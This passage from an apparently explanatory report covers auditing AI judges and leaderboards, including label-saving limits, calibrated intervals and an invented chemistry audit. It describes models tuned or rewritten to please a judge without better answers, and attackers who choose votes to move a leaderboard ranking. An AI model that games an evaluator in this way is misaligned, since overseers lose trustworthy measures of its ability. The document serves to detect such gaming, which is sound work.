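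The auditor then compares the rise from rewriting with the gaps in the ranking. If rewriting adds 100 Elo points, a lead of 60 points could come from presentation alone. A rise of 5 points would be reassuring, but only about the kind of tuning the auditor tried. A developer who trained a model against the judge for weeks might find a weakness that rewriting missed.

Rewriting answers is more suitable than choosing among fresh ones, because choosing can change accuracy, as it did in Arcadia Alignment's experiment. For tasks such as essays, where presentation is part of the quality, the auditor needs another measure of quality to tell whether a change improved the work or only pleased the judge.

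### How many labels an audit needs

Each answer that the auditor marks against the ground truth gives one *label*. Labels are expensive, so auditors would like to use a few of them to correct a large number of cheap marks from the judge. The standard correction is

```
corrected score = judge's average mark on the unlabelled answers
                  + average of (true mark − judge's mark) on the labelled ones
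```

Suppose the judge accepts 85% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, it accepts 86%, but only 78% are correct. The judge's acceptance rate is 8 points too high, so the corrected score is 77%. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, but the 8-point estimate comes from only 200 labels and has its own margin of error.

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much such corrections can help. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. However many marks the judge supplies, the correction can make each label worth at most

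```
1 / (1 − ρ²)
```

ordinary labels. They also prove that ρ² cannot exceed one-half if the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. In that case, a label is worth at most two, and no correction saves more than half of them.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge that is no more accurate makes at least 100 mistakes marking the answers. If it makes exactly 100, its marks are most useful when it rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Even then, half the answers it rejects are right, and ρ² is 0.44, so each label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. A judge that accepts every answer also makes 100 mistakes, and so agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its marks save no labels.

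In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings above this limit only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Most savings were well below it.

The limit applies to unbiased estimates of one model's average score, based on randomly chosen labels and a judge that marks each answer right or wrong. The score can be accuracy, the share of safe responses, or the share of contests won according to an expert. If the judge gives probabilities instead, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the standard correction but not for every possible one. The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with some proofs and programs, because the judge may then be more accurate at marking than the model is at answering. It also doesn't generally apply to the gap between two models' scores, because errors common to both can cancel.

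Suppose model A is right on 80% of questions and model B on 77%, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% level. Suppose also that when both answer the same questions, only A is right on 10% of them, only B on 7%, and neither on 13%. The number of questions for which the auditor needs the correct answer depends on the design:

| Design | Known answers needed |
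|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 5,880 |
| The same, with the best correction the limit allows | 2,940 |
| The same questions for both models | 1,475 |
| The same questions, skipping those on which the models agree | 440 at most |

When the models answer different questions, their scores are independent, so the limit on each score also applies to the gap between them. Giving both models the same questions saves more than the best possible correction and doesn't require a judge. The last design works because two models that give the same final answer are both right or both wrong, and the auditor can estimate the gap without knowing which. It suits questions with short answers and won't help with essays.

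### Why a mostly correct order is not proof

This limit is compatible with Remeli and Hardt's finding that judges with no answer key often order models correctly, because a ranking can be right even if nobody has enough evidence to prove it. Dorner and colleagues themselves simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time and erred at random, and its ranking was almost perfect because random errors cancel out.

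To certify the order, an auditor has to rule out errors that favour one model, and a high rate of agreement with the truth isn't enough to do that. A judge that agrees with the truth on 95% of each model's answers could still raise one model's score by 5 points and lower another's by 5. Without further assumptions, such a judge guarantees the order only of models more than 10 points apart. To guarantee the order of models 3 points apart, it would have to agree with the truth on more than 98.5% of each model's answers.

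Suppose a method has misordered 8% of pairs in the past. A ranking of five models contains ten pairs, so on average fewer than one will be wrong. Someone choosing a chatbot can reasonably accept that error rate, but a regulator who needs to know whether one particular model is better than another can't, because errors are most likely between models of similar ability, and the top models are often similar.

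### Calibrating ratings on past errors

A margin of error calculated from the verdicts alone doesn't account for the judge's bias. Kargi and Salinas estimate this bias using models that already have ratings based on human votes. They compared eight judges' ratings of 55 Chatbot Arena models with the human ratings and found that every judge rated strong models too high and weak ones too low.

They attribute much of this to the way a fit treats a narrow win and a decisive one alike. Their judges scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the difference between the two average scores measures how decisive the win was. They convert this difference into a probability before fitting the ratings:

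```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × score difference))
```

Human votes on other models determine β. If β is 0.5, a one-point difference counts as a 62% chance of winning and a four-point difference as 88%. Converting score differences this way reduced the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points but hardly affected the models' order, so it helps mainly when the size of a lead matters.

Kargi and Salinas then add an interval using *conformal prediction*, which bases the margin of error for a new case on how large the errors were in earlier ones. For each model with a human rating, they divide the error in its judge-based rating by that rating's standard error, which they estimate by resampling the verdicts. If 90% of these ratios are below 4, a new model with a standard error of 10 points gets an interval that extends 40 points either side of its rating. A 90% interval needs at least nine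 models with human ratings. The typical interval in their tests was between 74 and 143 points wide, depending on the judge, compared with 132 to 261 without the conversion to probabilities.

The intervals contained the human rating 92–96% of the time. But the guarantee assumes that new models resemble the earlier ones. When Kargi and Salinas reused the old ratios on a dataset with newer models, coverage fell to 71%. Recalculating the ratios from human ratings of some of those models raised coverage to 94%. In another test, on models that first appeared within weeks of the cutoff, coverage was 93% without any human votes on them.

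These intervals estimate where human voters would rank a model, which may not reflect its ability. An auditor with enough models could calibrate the intervals on anchor-set results instead.

### How few votes can change the leader

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, look for the few votes that matter most. They calculate how much each vote moves the Bradley-Terry ratings, change those with the largest effect on the result in question, and refit. The table shows how many changes their search needed to replace the top model:

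| Set of votes | Total votes | Votes to remove | Votes to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena sample | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, with expert voters | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

If reversing three votes in 57,477 changes the leader, the top two models are practically tied. The rest of the ranking is more stable. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes in the Chatbot Arena sample changed the order of less than 1% of model pairs, and 30 random changes had almost no effect. It also took more reversals to produce a statistically clear change. One reversed vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but it took 12 to separate their confidence intervals in the new order.

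Someone trying to manipulate a leaderboard can choose which votes to cast. Oyarhoseini and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees one pair at a time and may vote or pass. The attacker needed about 74 votes on average to move a model across a chosen boundary, compared with 92 for an earlier method. Leaderboard operators can also change the order by removing a model. Removing the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena sample, along with the 6% of votes that involved it, changed the ranks of 28 other models, one by ten places.

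An auditor can run the same search on a weak judge's verdicts and compare the number of reversals with the number of verdicts that change when the judge sees the same answers again. If the two numbers are similar, the overseer should report a tie. A large number of reversals rules out a lead that arose by chance, but the lead could still come from the judge's bias.

### A worked audit

Everything in this example is invented. An overseer wants to rank five models by their ability to answer chemistry questions. A small language model compares every pair on 400 questions, which gives 4,000 verdicts, with no more cycles than noise would explain. The auditor has another 400 questions that a laboratory has settled but not published:

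| Model | Rating from the judge | Accuracy on the anchor set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1620 | 71% |
| B | 1590 | 74% |
| C | 1540 | 66% |
| D | 1450 | 58% |
| E | 1300 | 41% |

A leads B by 30 points, give or take 23 if the verdicts are independent. On the anchor set, B leads by 3 percentage points, give or take 4. The judge's preference for A is probably not due to chance, but the auditor has no evidence that A is more accurate. Every other pair is in the same order in both columns, and its difference in accuracy is larger than the margin of error.

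The remaining checks give mixed results:

| Check | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| C with full, quarter and sixteenth computing time | Judge ranks them correctly, with answers capped at one length | Pass |
| A judge from another developer | Same order, except that B is first | Pass below the top two |
| A weaker judge | D and E stay in place, but A, B and C are within 20 points | Fail for the top three |
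| C's answers rewritten to please the judge | Rating rises from 1540 to 1660 | Fail |
| Fewest reversed verdicts that put B first | 38 of 4,000 | Fail, given the anchor results |

The rewritten version of C outranks every model, although its final answers haven't changed. Its gain of 120 points is larger than every gap between neighbouring models except the one between D and E. The order of C and D still stands because the anchor set confirms it independently, but the judge's ratings alone could not have established it.

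The audit supports choosing A or B over the other models to answer similar questions, and deciding between those two on price or speed. The evidence comes from the anchor set as well as the judge, so it doesn't depend on how lenient the judge is.

The ratings aren't yet suitable for tracking progress. If C's developer released a new version that scored 1660, the overseer couldn't tell whether it had improved at chemistry or at writing. The weaker judge's results also suggest that differences between strong models will become harder to see as the models improve. The overseer could use the ratings to decide which new models to examine first, then measure each one on fresh anchor questions before reporting progress.

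The audit doesn't support clearing any of the models for release. Even B was wrong on 26% of the anchor questions, and whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what people will use B for, not on its rank. Hong found that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index still fell short of its standard for an employee. None of the chemistry questions tested whether a model would help someone make a poison or sabotage an experiment, so a decision to release one would need separate tests of dangerous abilities and conduct.
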